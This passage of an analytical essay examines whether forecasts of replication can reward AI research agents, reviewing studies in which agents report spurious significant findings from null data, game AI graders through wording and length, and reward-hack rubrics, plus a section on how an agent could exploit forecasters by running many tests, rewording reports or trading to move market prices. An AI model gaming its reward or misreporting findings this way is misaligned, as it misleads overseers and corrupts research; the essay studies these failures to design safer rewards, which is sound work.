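In machine learning, too, a result may hold only for the data it was tested on. Suppose an agent trains a model to detect pneumonia from chest scans, and the training and test data include scans of the same patients. The model can score well by recognising patients instead of the disease. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same accuracy, but the model may fail on new patients. This is an example of data leakage, in which the way researchers collect, sample or prepare their data creates a spurious link between the inputs and the answer. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects 20 papers that document such errors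 across 17 fields, affecting 329 papers in total.

A replicability reward works well if the replication applies the finished model to new patients. The leaky model then fails, and the agent learns to keep its training and test data apart. If the developer rewards reproducibility instead because it is easier to check, the agent learns only to write code that runs. A replication can also miss the leak if the replicating team collects new scans but splits them with the agent's code. Scans of the same patient will again end up in both the training and test sets, and the inflated accuracy will replicate, as the coin result did.

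Premise 5 is therefore most plausible when the main risk is that a finding is a fluke, and much less plausible when the agent chooses its own questions and the replications copy its methods.

### Paying for information

One way to stop an agent from collecting rewards for obvious claims is to pay for how much a study improves what people believe. Let q₀ be the probability that the claim holds, as judged before the study, and q₁ the probability afterwards. The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. The agent's reward is the log score of the later belief minus that of the earlier one:

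ln(q₁/q₀) if the claim holds, and ln[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)] if it doesn't.

| Belief before and after | Reward if the claim holds | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.99 | +0.04 | −1.61 |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.80 to 0.20 | −1.39 | +1.39 |

Research earns a lot for showing that an unlikely claim is true or that a popular claim is false, and almost nothing for confirming what everyone already believed. A reward for replicable positive findings would pay nothing for showing that a popular claim is false. The formula is the same as the profit of a trader who moves a market price from q₀ to q₁ under the logarithmic rule, with b = 1. As in the market, an agent that sets q₁ itself does best by reporting the probability it believes.

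This reward still can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so it brings back the delay. A developer could instead give the agent the expected reward immediately, calculated as if q₁ were correct. Moving a belief from 0.20 to 0.80 then earns 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.83. But this expected reward is never negative, however wrong the study is, so the agent no longer loses reward for persuading people of something false.

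In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a research system around a similar reward. The system proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. A language model judges several times whether each hypothesis is true, before and after it sees the result. If its average belief crosses 0.5, the hypothesis counts as a surprise, and the system explores related hypotheses further. Across 21 datasets, this method found 5% to 29% more surprises than other ways of searching. The reward doesn't depend on whether a finding holds in new data. Reviewers did find that about 98% of 175 sampled experiments tested what they were supposed to, but the sample came from a single dataset.

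People with advanced degrees in science or engineering also found 67% of the system's surprises surprising, compared with 11% to 21% when the search used the model's direct ratings of surprise, interest or usefulness as the reward. However, the findings averaged 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness in the same kind of human evaluation, about the same as findings from the other searches. Agarwal and colleagues think "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to rate consistently, but there is no sign that rewarding surprise led to more important findings.

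The log-score formula doesn't measure importance either. Moving a belief from 0.20 to 0.80 earns 1.39 whether the question is about students' favourite pen colour or a drug's ability to prevent strokes. The developer could multiply the reward by a weight for each question, but someone would have to set the weights. It may be simpler to let people choose the questions and let the agent decide how to answer them. The formula also doesn't guard against biased designs, since the agent still earns the full 1.39 if a flawed replication confirms its claim.

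Somebody also has to supply q₀, the belief before the study. The agent shouldn't do it, because it could lower q₀ from 0.20 to 0.05 and double its reward for a true claim from 1.39 to 2.77. A market or survey could supply it, but only for a small number of claims. A language model is fast enough, but the agent can earn rewards from gaps in the model's knowledge. If the model gives a well-known fact a probability of 0.50, the agent can raise this to 0.99 and earn 0.68 without telling researchers anything new.

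The belief also has to change as findings accumulate. AutoDiscovery's model judged each hypothesis without seeing the earlier results, so the system could be rewarded again for something those results already implied. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. In a smaller check, experts judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

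Using the updated beliefs as the reward didn't produce more genuine surprises, because the system still picked each hypothesis at random from a list of untested ones. It found about 31% more genuine surprises when it also skipped hypotheses that earlier findings already answered, removed near-duplicates and favoured unfamiliar topics.

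## Forecasting research done by AI

Almost all the forecasts described so far concerned findings by human researchers. Premise 3 requires forecasts to stay accurate when the findings come from a research agent, even before the agent has trained on the forecasts. There seems to be no study in which forecasters predicted the results of independent replications of an agent's claims, so the evidence on this premise is indirect.

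### When a cue stops working

Forecasters learn cues from past papers, for example that a result with a small p-value is more likely to replicate. Under distribution shift, new cases differ from the ones a forecaster learned from. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. A forecaster trained mostly on psychology may start to see more economics, but a tiny sample is still a bad sign. The shift is more serious when a cue no longer predicts replication as it used to, because the forecaster can then be confident and wrong. Calibration had already worsened in the third round of the Center for Open Science's contest, when the claims still came from human researchers.

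To see how a p-value can lose its meaning, suppose that 30% of the hypotheses researchers test are true, and that they run one planned test of each. Say a true effect gives a p-value below 0.005 half the time. If there is no effect, this happens 0.5% of the time. Among results with p below 0.005, the share that are true is

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.005) ≈ 0.98.

Now suppose an agent runs 100 independent tests on each dataset and reports the smallest p-value. When there is nothing to find, the smallest p-value is below 0.005 with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. Even if the agent gets such a p-value from every dataset that contains a true effect, the share falls to

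0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.39) ≈ 0.52.

Human researchers also try several analyses and report the best one, so the true share among published results is well below 98%. But a forecaster trained on past replications has learned roughly how much to trust a human researcher's p-value. It will overestimate the chance that a result replicates when the result comes from an agent that tries more analyses than people did.

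### Significant findings from data with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how hard current agents search. They simulated 100 datasets from a randomised trial of a scheme that helps people find work. Each dataset had 2,000 people at four sites, half of whom took part in the scheme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and health, at 6 and 12 months, and the scheme had no effect on any of them.

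The agent was told in its prompt that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". It was encouraged to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and asked to discuss the alternatives it had considered. The instructions fixed the basic statistical method, so the agent mainly had to decide what to look at.

In the simulated datasets, which contained no effect, a single planned test would have been significant about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding for 97 of 99 datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88 of 100, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74 of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 for 52 of 97 (54%). Simulated data might bring out unusual behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Luna real data from three published economics studies. They either reshuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody received,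 so there was again no effect to find. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result for 97% of these 102 datasets.

The agent's code was not at fault. For each finding it saved a program that repeated only the chosen analysis, and the researchers could run such programs on new data. They did this for versions of the trial in which the scheme really did raise employment, and also with no effect:

| True effect on employment at 12 months | GPT-6-Luna's finding is significant | Same analysis is significant in new data |
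|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 4–6% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 68% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 98% |

The last column is close to the chance that a replication of the same size would succeed. When there is no effect, the chance is about half the figure shown, because a replication usually counts as successful only if it also shows the same pattern as the original. A forecaster who checks only whether the finding is significant can't distinguish these three situations, even though replication would nearly always fail in one and nearly always succeed in another.

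Reading the whole report would give a forecaster more information. For 65% of its significant findings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote near the start of the report that the finding had failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 54%, GPT-6.1-Sol for 18% and GPT-6-Luna for 1%. Three of the four agents also corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300, but none returned the corrected p-value as the main result. A forecaster that learned to look for these warnings would catch many of Claude Sonnet 5.5's false findings and almost none of GPT-6-Luna's.

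### Rerunning the agent

Nobody can rerun a human researcher's search from the beginning, but an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the agent's p-value:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and saves a program for its chosen analysis, with a p-value of u.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, typically a tenth of the participants, and run the saved program on each. They separate the subsamples with a p-value of u or less from the rest.
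3. They give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent with the original prompt, and record whether it chooses the same analysis.
4. They compare how often the agent makes this choice when the result looks good (a₁) and when it does not (a₀).

The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀].

If the result does not affect the agent's choice, a₁ equals a₀ and the formula returns u. On the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis again in 10.1% of the favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. With these rates, the formula changes a reported p-value of 0.01 to about 0.25.

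The correction was much smaller for a well-known dataset on fast-food restaurants, which economists had used to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. The agent's rates on this dataset were 12.6% and 7.2%, and its p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis about 90% of the time whatever the result, so its p-value didn't change. It almost always declined the prompt's request to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. But the same model reported significant findings for 74 of the 100 simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

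The correction cut false positives from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated trials, with 640 reruns per finding, and from 97% to 5.9% on the real data, with 240 reruns. It also misses some real effects. For the effect of 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test was significant 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment planned in advance. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no rerun chose the original analysis, so there was nothing to estimate. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and it does not correct for a biased design.

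A developer could show the corrected p-value to the forecaster, which would restore some of the meaning that a p-value has in a planned study. The developer could also make the agent commit to an analysis before it sees the data. This would take fewer resources, but the agent could not explore the data before choosing its analysis.

### How much depends on the prompt

Agents look less prone to bias in other experiments. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex survey data from many countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times per prompt. In one prompt, the researchers told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents.

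A more direct prompt asked the agents to select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis". The estimates again changed little, but the number of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code rarely lowered its standard of evidence openly. More often its plan didn't include a standard, which allowed it to count mixed results as support.

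These results are compatible with those of the simulated trials. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every estimate the agents produced, while Gunsilius and colleagues examined only the finding each agent chose to report. An agent can run a balanced set of analyses and still report an unrepresentative one. The immigration task also fixed the hypothesis in advance, whereas agents in the simulated trials could move on to another outcome or subgroup whenever a result was disappointing. A research agent that chooses its own questions would have at least as much freedom as the agents in those trials.

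*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that assigning a belief to an AI agent was enough to change its estimates. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The gap between the estimates of agents assigned pro- and anti-immigration beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with those views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Gunsilius and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of the agents reported a significant result in line with its assigned belief. A forecaster that had learned to correct for this bias in the older model would therefore have misjudged research done by the newer ones.

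*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), the largest of these experiments, had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. The agents had to estimate a fixed quantity but could choose how to prepare the data and which model to fit. Telling them that the hypothesis was plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. When the prompt openly encouraged them to look for support, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when the prompt called it implausible.

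How much of the agent's work a forecaster can see may also matter. Bertran and colleagues had a language model read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate output. The model rejected 23% of analyses under the neutral prompt and 57% under the strongest one. Miao and colleagues showed their reviewers only a structured summary of each final analysis, about as much as a reader learns from a typical paper. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and most of the human reviewers found none in 31 of the 40 they checked. The tasks and standards differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But selecting among analyses leaves no error in the final one for a reviewer to find, so a forecaster should get the full record and the prompt as well as the report.

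### Ideas before and after the experiments

Human experts also misjudge AI-generated research in a way they don't misjudge human research. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out one idea about language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers chose their topics but received an idea at random, without knowing where it came from. They each spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method.

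Experts had rated all the ideas in an earlier study, before anyone tried them. A new group of 58 experts then rated the finished projects without knowing who or what had proposed them. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
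| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The effectiveness ratings are the closest to a forecast, since the first group had to guess how well each idea would work. On average, they were about right for the human ideas and almost two points too high for the AI ideas. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Their final averages were also lower, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

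The researchers spent about 19 hours less on the average AI idea, which might explain part of the fall in ratings, although reviewers rated the code as equally good and the projects as equally faithful to the original ideas. The final ratings are also opinions, though they are based on real results. Newer models may propose better ideas. Still, if a developer had used the first ratings as a reward, the AI ideas would have received more than the human ones, and the later ratings give no evidence that they deserved more.

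The ratings also ranked ideas poorly, which matters more for a reward than a constant error does. The correlation between ratings before and after the experiments was mostly weak, and it was moderately negative for the excitement ratings of AI-generated ideas.

### Forecasts of machine-learning experiments

Machine learning is a convenient field for testing forecasts because a computer can run the experiments in hours or days. The forecasts are usually about a benchmark score rather than whether a finding replicates.

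*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* describes a system that predicts which of two research ideas scored better on a set of benchmarks. The system combines a literature search tool with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas from past papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with 51% for GPT-4.1 without the training. The scoring was harsh on untrained models, because each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in a different order, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong. On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time.

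Those ideas came from published papers. On 35 unpublished projects, some of which tested AI-generated ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. This is the most relevant figure for a research agent. It is lower than the 77%, as expected under distribution shift, but it is very imprecise. If it rests on 35 independent comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes both the earlier 77% and the 50% expected from guessing.

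Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Claude Opus 5 forecast how much a change, such as a new learning-rate schedule, would improve an AI system. Their dataset contained 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the changes in exactly the right order and 0 if the predicted and actual orders are unrelated. Across five settings, the model averaged 0.51 when it saw no earlier experiments and 0.77 when it saw some from the same setting. Two simple statistical methods given the same earlier experiments averaged 0.56 and 0.60.

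Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different group of five settings. The simple methods reached only 0.36 and 0.25 there, and one of their mistakes came from distribution shift. Muon is a method for adjusting a model during training, and in most of the other settings' records, changes involving Muon had improved the results. A method that looks for similar past experiments therefore predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the result in a setting called Nanochat by 0.018 on the measure used. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without seeing any records, predicted that the variant would make the result worse by 0.035, presumably because it could account for Nanochat's starting point.

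In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) set an easier task. Their forecasters received the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings and code, and predicted the rest. The skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth curves from carefully recorded runs, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13.

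Forecasting skill fell sharply on runs uploaded by 184 members of the public, often with few measurements. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31 on these runs, compared with 0.65 on the smooth curves. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail. In forecasting the progress of research agents, the forecasters could rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, but for a single agent's run they did no better than repeating the last value.

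These forecasts are good enough to help decide which experiments to run first. Wang and colleagues found that an automated research process achieved 15.8% more improvement from the same number of experiments when the forecaster had records from the same setting. But these forecasters predict what will happen if somebody runs an experiment, whereas a replication forecaster has to judge whether a result the agent already has came from trying many things until one appeared to work by chance.

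### Five language models judge an agent's claims

Takagi's *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?* comes closest to that task. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, with roles such as sceptic, optimist and methodologist, read a research agent's claims and gave the probability that each was correct. The "market price" was the average of the five answers, with no trading. For the 17 claims that Takagi could score, the average had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always saying 0.5.

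Roughly 70% to 75% of the claims counted as correct, so a constant forecast of 0.7 would have scored about 0.2. The market's score of 0.177 is only slightly better, and there were only 17 claims. Changing a single outcome could have moved the score by about as much as this difference. The market gave a probability of 0.28 to one claim that counted as correct, and if that claim had counted as incorrect, the market would have scored about 0.15.

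The outcomes are a bigger problem than the sample size, because nobody replicated the claims. Takagi used a claim's status of verified or rejected where it had one, and counted the others as correct if the agent's own confidence was at least 0.7 and as incorrect if it was below 0.5. The models apparently read the full file for each claim, including the status and the confidence, so they could have scored well by copying the agent's assessment of its own claims. The experiment shows that such a market is cheap to run, at less than $0.50 in total, but it provides very little evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

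### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with a random sample of claims that an AI agent wrote after running its own studies. Forecasters would submit their probabilities that each claim would replicate before any replication began. Teams with no stake in the agent would then collect new data and use their own code, to avoid repeating the agent's mistakes. The same forecasters should also judge similar claims by human researchers, because otherwise a poor score could just mean that the topic was hard. Giving some forecasters only the report and others the full record would show how much the record helps.

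The test would have to be fairly large. If forecasters have an AUC of 0.75 and half of 100 claims replicate, the 95% interval for the AUC is about ±0.10. With 100 AI claims and 100 human ones, the interval for the difference in AUC is about ±0.14, so the test could easily miss a fall from 0.75 on human claims to 0.65 on AI claims. With 400 of each, the interval shrinks to about ±0.07. If only 10 of 100 AI claims replicate, the interval for their AUC widens to about ±0.18.

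A program as slow as SCORE would finish long after the agent was out of date. Online survey experiments would be quicker, since researchers can recruit a new sample in days. Simulated trials like those of Gunsilius and colleagues would be quicker still. A researcher could mix datasets with and without real effects, have an agent write up a finding from each, and ask forecasters for the chance that it holds in new data. The computer can then generate the new data and settle every claim the same day. Simulated participants don't misunderstand questions or drop out for unexpected reasons, so accurate forecasts in these trials wouldn't prove that the forecasts work on real research. But if forecasters couldn't spot the datasets without real effects, they wouldn't meet premise 3, and finding that out would cost very little.

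## How a research agent could exploit the forecasters

Premise 4 is that forecasts still predict replication after the agent has trained on them. The existing accuracy figures don't test this, because they come from papers whose authors wanted to impress editors and colleagues, not to raise a forecast of replication. Once training favours whatever the forecaster rates highly, the forecaster sees a different set of findings, and its past accuracy may not carry over to them.

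This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen. Three mechanisms matter most here: the agent can benefit from the forecaster's random errors, change the cues the forecaster relies on, or influence the forecaster directly.

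### Selection on noise

Suppose an agent drafts reports of twenty findings, each with a 0.50 chance of replicating. The forecaster is right on average, but its individual forecasts have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The agent submits only the draft with the highest forecast. The largest of twenty such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so this draft gets a forecast of about 0.69. Its chance of replicating is still 0.50. The agent has done nothing dishonest, but the developer gives it a reward that is 0.19 too high.

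*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports an example of what statisticians call the winner's curse, in a system that improves a research agent's instructions. The system keeps the version that scores best on 24 tasks. Because the judge's scores vary randomly, that version's score is probably too high.

Selection can still help if the drafts differ in quality. Let the true chances vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, as much as the errors do. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14, and the best of twenty averages about 0.76. Its expected chance of replicating is

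0.50 + [0.10² / (0.10² + 0.10²)] × (0.76 − 0.50) = 0.63.

Half of the apparent gain is real. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart and point out that it affects every inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, describes it as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' theorem can be used to correct for it. In this example, the developer would halve the distance between each forecast and 0.50. With 200 drafts, the highest forecast averages 0.89 and that draft's true chance of replicating averages 0.69, so selecting from more drafts keeps helping.

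That conclusion depends on the errors being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, strong selection can become useless or even harmful. Suppose one draft in 100 has a flaw the forecaster can't see, so the forecast is 0.95 when the true chance is 0.05. For every other draft, the forecast is exactly right, and the true chances vary as before.

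| Drafts to choose from | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Average true chance for the best-rated draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.57 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.15 |

A test on 100 ordinary papers would reveal about one bad mistake, so this forecaster would look excellent. Using it to choose from 20 drafts still improves the result, but using it to choose from 200 gives a far worse result than picking a draft at random.

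Light selection has worked in practice. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had language models propose claims about which changes to a machine-learning model work better under which conditions. They checked each claim exactly against tables of results for every possible design. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten claims directly, 79% were true. When it drafted 30 and kept ten in a second step, 83% of the ten were true, and the number of true claims that other models had rated unlikely rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per ten. Much of the improvement came from a few claims that recurred across runs, so it may not carry over to a wider range of questions.

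### Cues that are cheap to change

Training also changes what the agent produces. A cue that predicts replication among existing papers can stop predicting it when somebody changes the cue on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that rewards long answers. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. Similarly, confident wording would stop predicting replication if an agent always wrote confidently.

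The cues that forecasters use differ in how easily an agent can change them:

| Cue | How forecasters use it | How an agent can change it without making the finding truer | Does pursuing it improve the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | A very small p-value raises the forecast | Run many tests and report the smallest p-value, which costs almost nothing | Only if the agent must fix its analysis in advance |
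| Sample size | A larger sample raises the forecast | Count repeated measurements as separate people, which is cheap but easy to check; recruiting more people is expensive | Usually, because estimates become more precise |
| Plausibility | A claim that fits existing beliefs gets a higher forecast | Invent an explanation after seeing the result, which costs almost nothing | Partly: fewer far-fetched claims, but more obvious ones |
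| Wording | A detailed, confident description raises the forecast | Rewrite the report, which costs almost nothing | No, unless the added detail is accurate and useful |
| Shared data | Open files may suggest that the researchers were careful | Upload the files, which is cheap | Yes, since others can find mistakes, but the finding itself is no more likely to replicate |

Sample size is probably the safest of these cues to reward, but it can mislead when samples are very large. A forecaster may have learned from studies of 50 to 2,000 people that larger studies replicate more often. An agent could compare two groups of a million records each, which gives a standard error of √(2/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0014 standard deviations. A difference of 0.01 would then have a z-score of about 7, though it might be caused by slightly different record-keeping. An experiment with a few hundred new participants would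 almost never detect a difference that small. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for cases like this, where a cue moves outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the truth.

The p-value is much easier to exploit. If there is no effect, a single test gives a p-value below 0.05 five times in 100. The chance that at least one of 14 independent tests does so is

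1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

Suppose the forecaster gives a finding a 0.6 chance of replicating if its p-value is below 0.05 and a 0.2 chance otherwise, and the agent's reward equals that forecast. An agent that runs one planned test where there is no effect earns 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.22 on average. If it runs 14 such tests and reports only the one with the lowest p-value, it earns about 0.40. A significant finding has a 2.5% chance of replicating whether the agent ran one test or 14, because the replication has to be significant and also match the pattern of the original.

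Improving a study honestly takes more work. A study with 100 people in each of two groups finds a significant result 29% of the time when the real effect is 0.2 standard deviations. The agent could raise this to 81% by recruiting 600 more people, whereas the dishonest method needs only 13 more tests. If a stricter forecaster trusts only p-values below 0.005, the agent needs 139 tests for a better than even chance of getting one, which is a lot of work for a person but very little for a computer.

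The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. In some training attempts it happens to run more tests, those attempts earn more reward on average, and training makes the habit more frequent. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents already report many false positives without this incentive.

An agent can gain just as much by changing how it writes an answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for finding defects in which a revised prompt used vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects didn't change. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its reward rose. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

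In a well-known story, probably invented, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* compares rewarding papers for their wording to this scheme. The comparison is an untested argument, but it is more convincing for wording than for any other cue in the table.

### Influencing the forecaster

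An agent can also learn what convinces a particular forecaster. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on scores from different grading models and measured real quality with two stronger graders. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward was not a gain in real quality.

Neither grading model could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and models trained on its scores invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. The other gave higher scores to answers that showed signs of diligence. Models trained on its scores left 67% or 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

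Both graders failed to penalise a model for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, but they gave no extra reward for it either, and the habit didn't become more common. By analogy, a forecaster who overlooks coding mistakes gives an agent no reason to make more of them, but one who rates tidy results highly gives the agent a reason to leave out untidy ones. A developer therefore needs to know what a forecaster rewards too highly, as well as how often the forecaster is wrong.

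If the forecast is a market price, an agent with an account can raise it by trading. Under the logarithmic pricing rule with b = 100, moving a price from 0.50 to 0.60 takes 40.5 "yes" shares, which cost 22.3 tokens. If the true chance is 0.50, the shares pay back 20.3 tokens on average, so the agent expects to lose only about 2 tokens. A trader who knows the true chance can expect to earn the same 2 tokens by moving the price back, which is little reward for reading a paper closely.

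Researchers disagree about how long such manipulation lasts. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) note in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that much of the earlier literature expects other traders to undo it quickly. In one racetrack experiment, the effect of random bets seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on politics, technology and other topics. They raised the price by five percentage points in some markets, lowered it by five in others and left the rest alone. Only 25% of the effect had disappeared after a week and about 44% after 60 days.

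Markets with at least the median number of traders recovered faster, losing 33% of a push's effect on the price in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. The average market had 27 traders, while the replication markets on COVID-19 preprints averaged 16 per claim. Replication markets usually close after about two weeks, so most of the effect of a small push might remain when they close.

Manifold users bet for charity donations and status, but Rasooly and Rozzi found similar results in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They pushed prices by amounts small enough to look plausible, and traders might correct larger pushes more. Traders would probably be more suspicious if they knew that an agent profits from high prices. A developer can bar the agent from trading, which is much simpler than any remedy for persuasive writing.

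An agent may also miss the same flaws as its forecaster without trying to. Suppose it checks 100 flawed findings, detects the flaws in 80 and discards those. A forecaster that also detects 80% of flaws, but whose misses are unrelated to the agent's, would catch about 16 of the remaining 20. A forecaster built from the same model might catch none, because the agent has already discarded every finding that the model can recognise as flawed.

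In an experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, graders rated answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high relative to answers from other families. But the trained models exploited related graders no more than unrelated ones. The experiment used small models and trained every grader on the same data, so it tests only the effect of a common origin. An agent and a forecaster that are copies of one large model could still share more mistakes.

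### Evidence from training against other graders

No one appears to have rewarded a research agent with forecasts of replication and then tried to replicate its findings. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trains agents on a different task, carrying out replications, and has a model grade their work. We therefore have to use evidence about other graders to infer what happens to forecasts under optimisation pressure.

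In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A grading model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On answers the model gave before this training, the weaker of two graders agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, which would be good accuracy for a forecaster of replication.

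This accuracy fell during training. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The model often earned false credit by meeting half of a two-part criterion, or by staying on topic without making the required point.

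Training also made answers worse in ways the rubric barely covered. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain. After training with the stronger grader, judges who used the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%, because the trained model's answers, though more complete, were less accurate and much longer. Even a perfect forecaster of replication would leave a similar gap, since replicability is only part of what a developer wants. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting, and their judges were also models, but scores on an independent medical benchmark also fell late in training with the weaker grader.

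The closest example in research comes from Yang and Shi, who had a model revise the instructions and procedure for generating claims to raise their scores from an AI judge of novelty and quality. The scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68% for the three models they tested. The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and those were the kinds most often true. This result comes from a single optimisation run. A forecaster of replication would reward obvious claims, but a developer who added a bonus for novelty could run into the same problem.

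Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that aims for a high score from an accurate grader behaves just like one that aims to do the task well.

The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two goals conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task.

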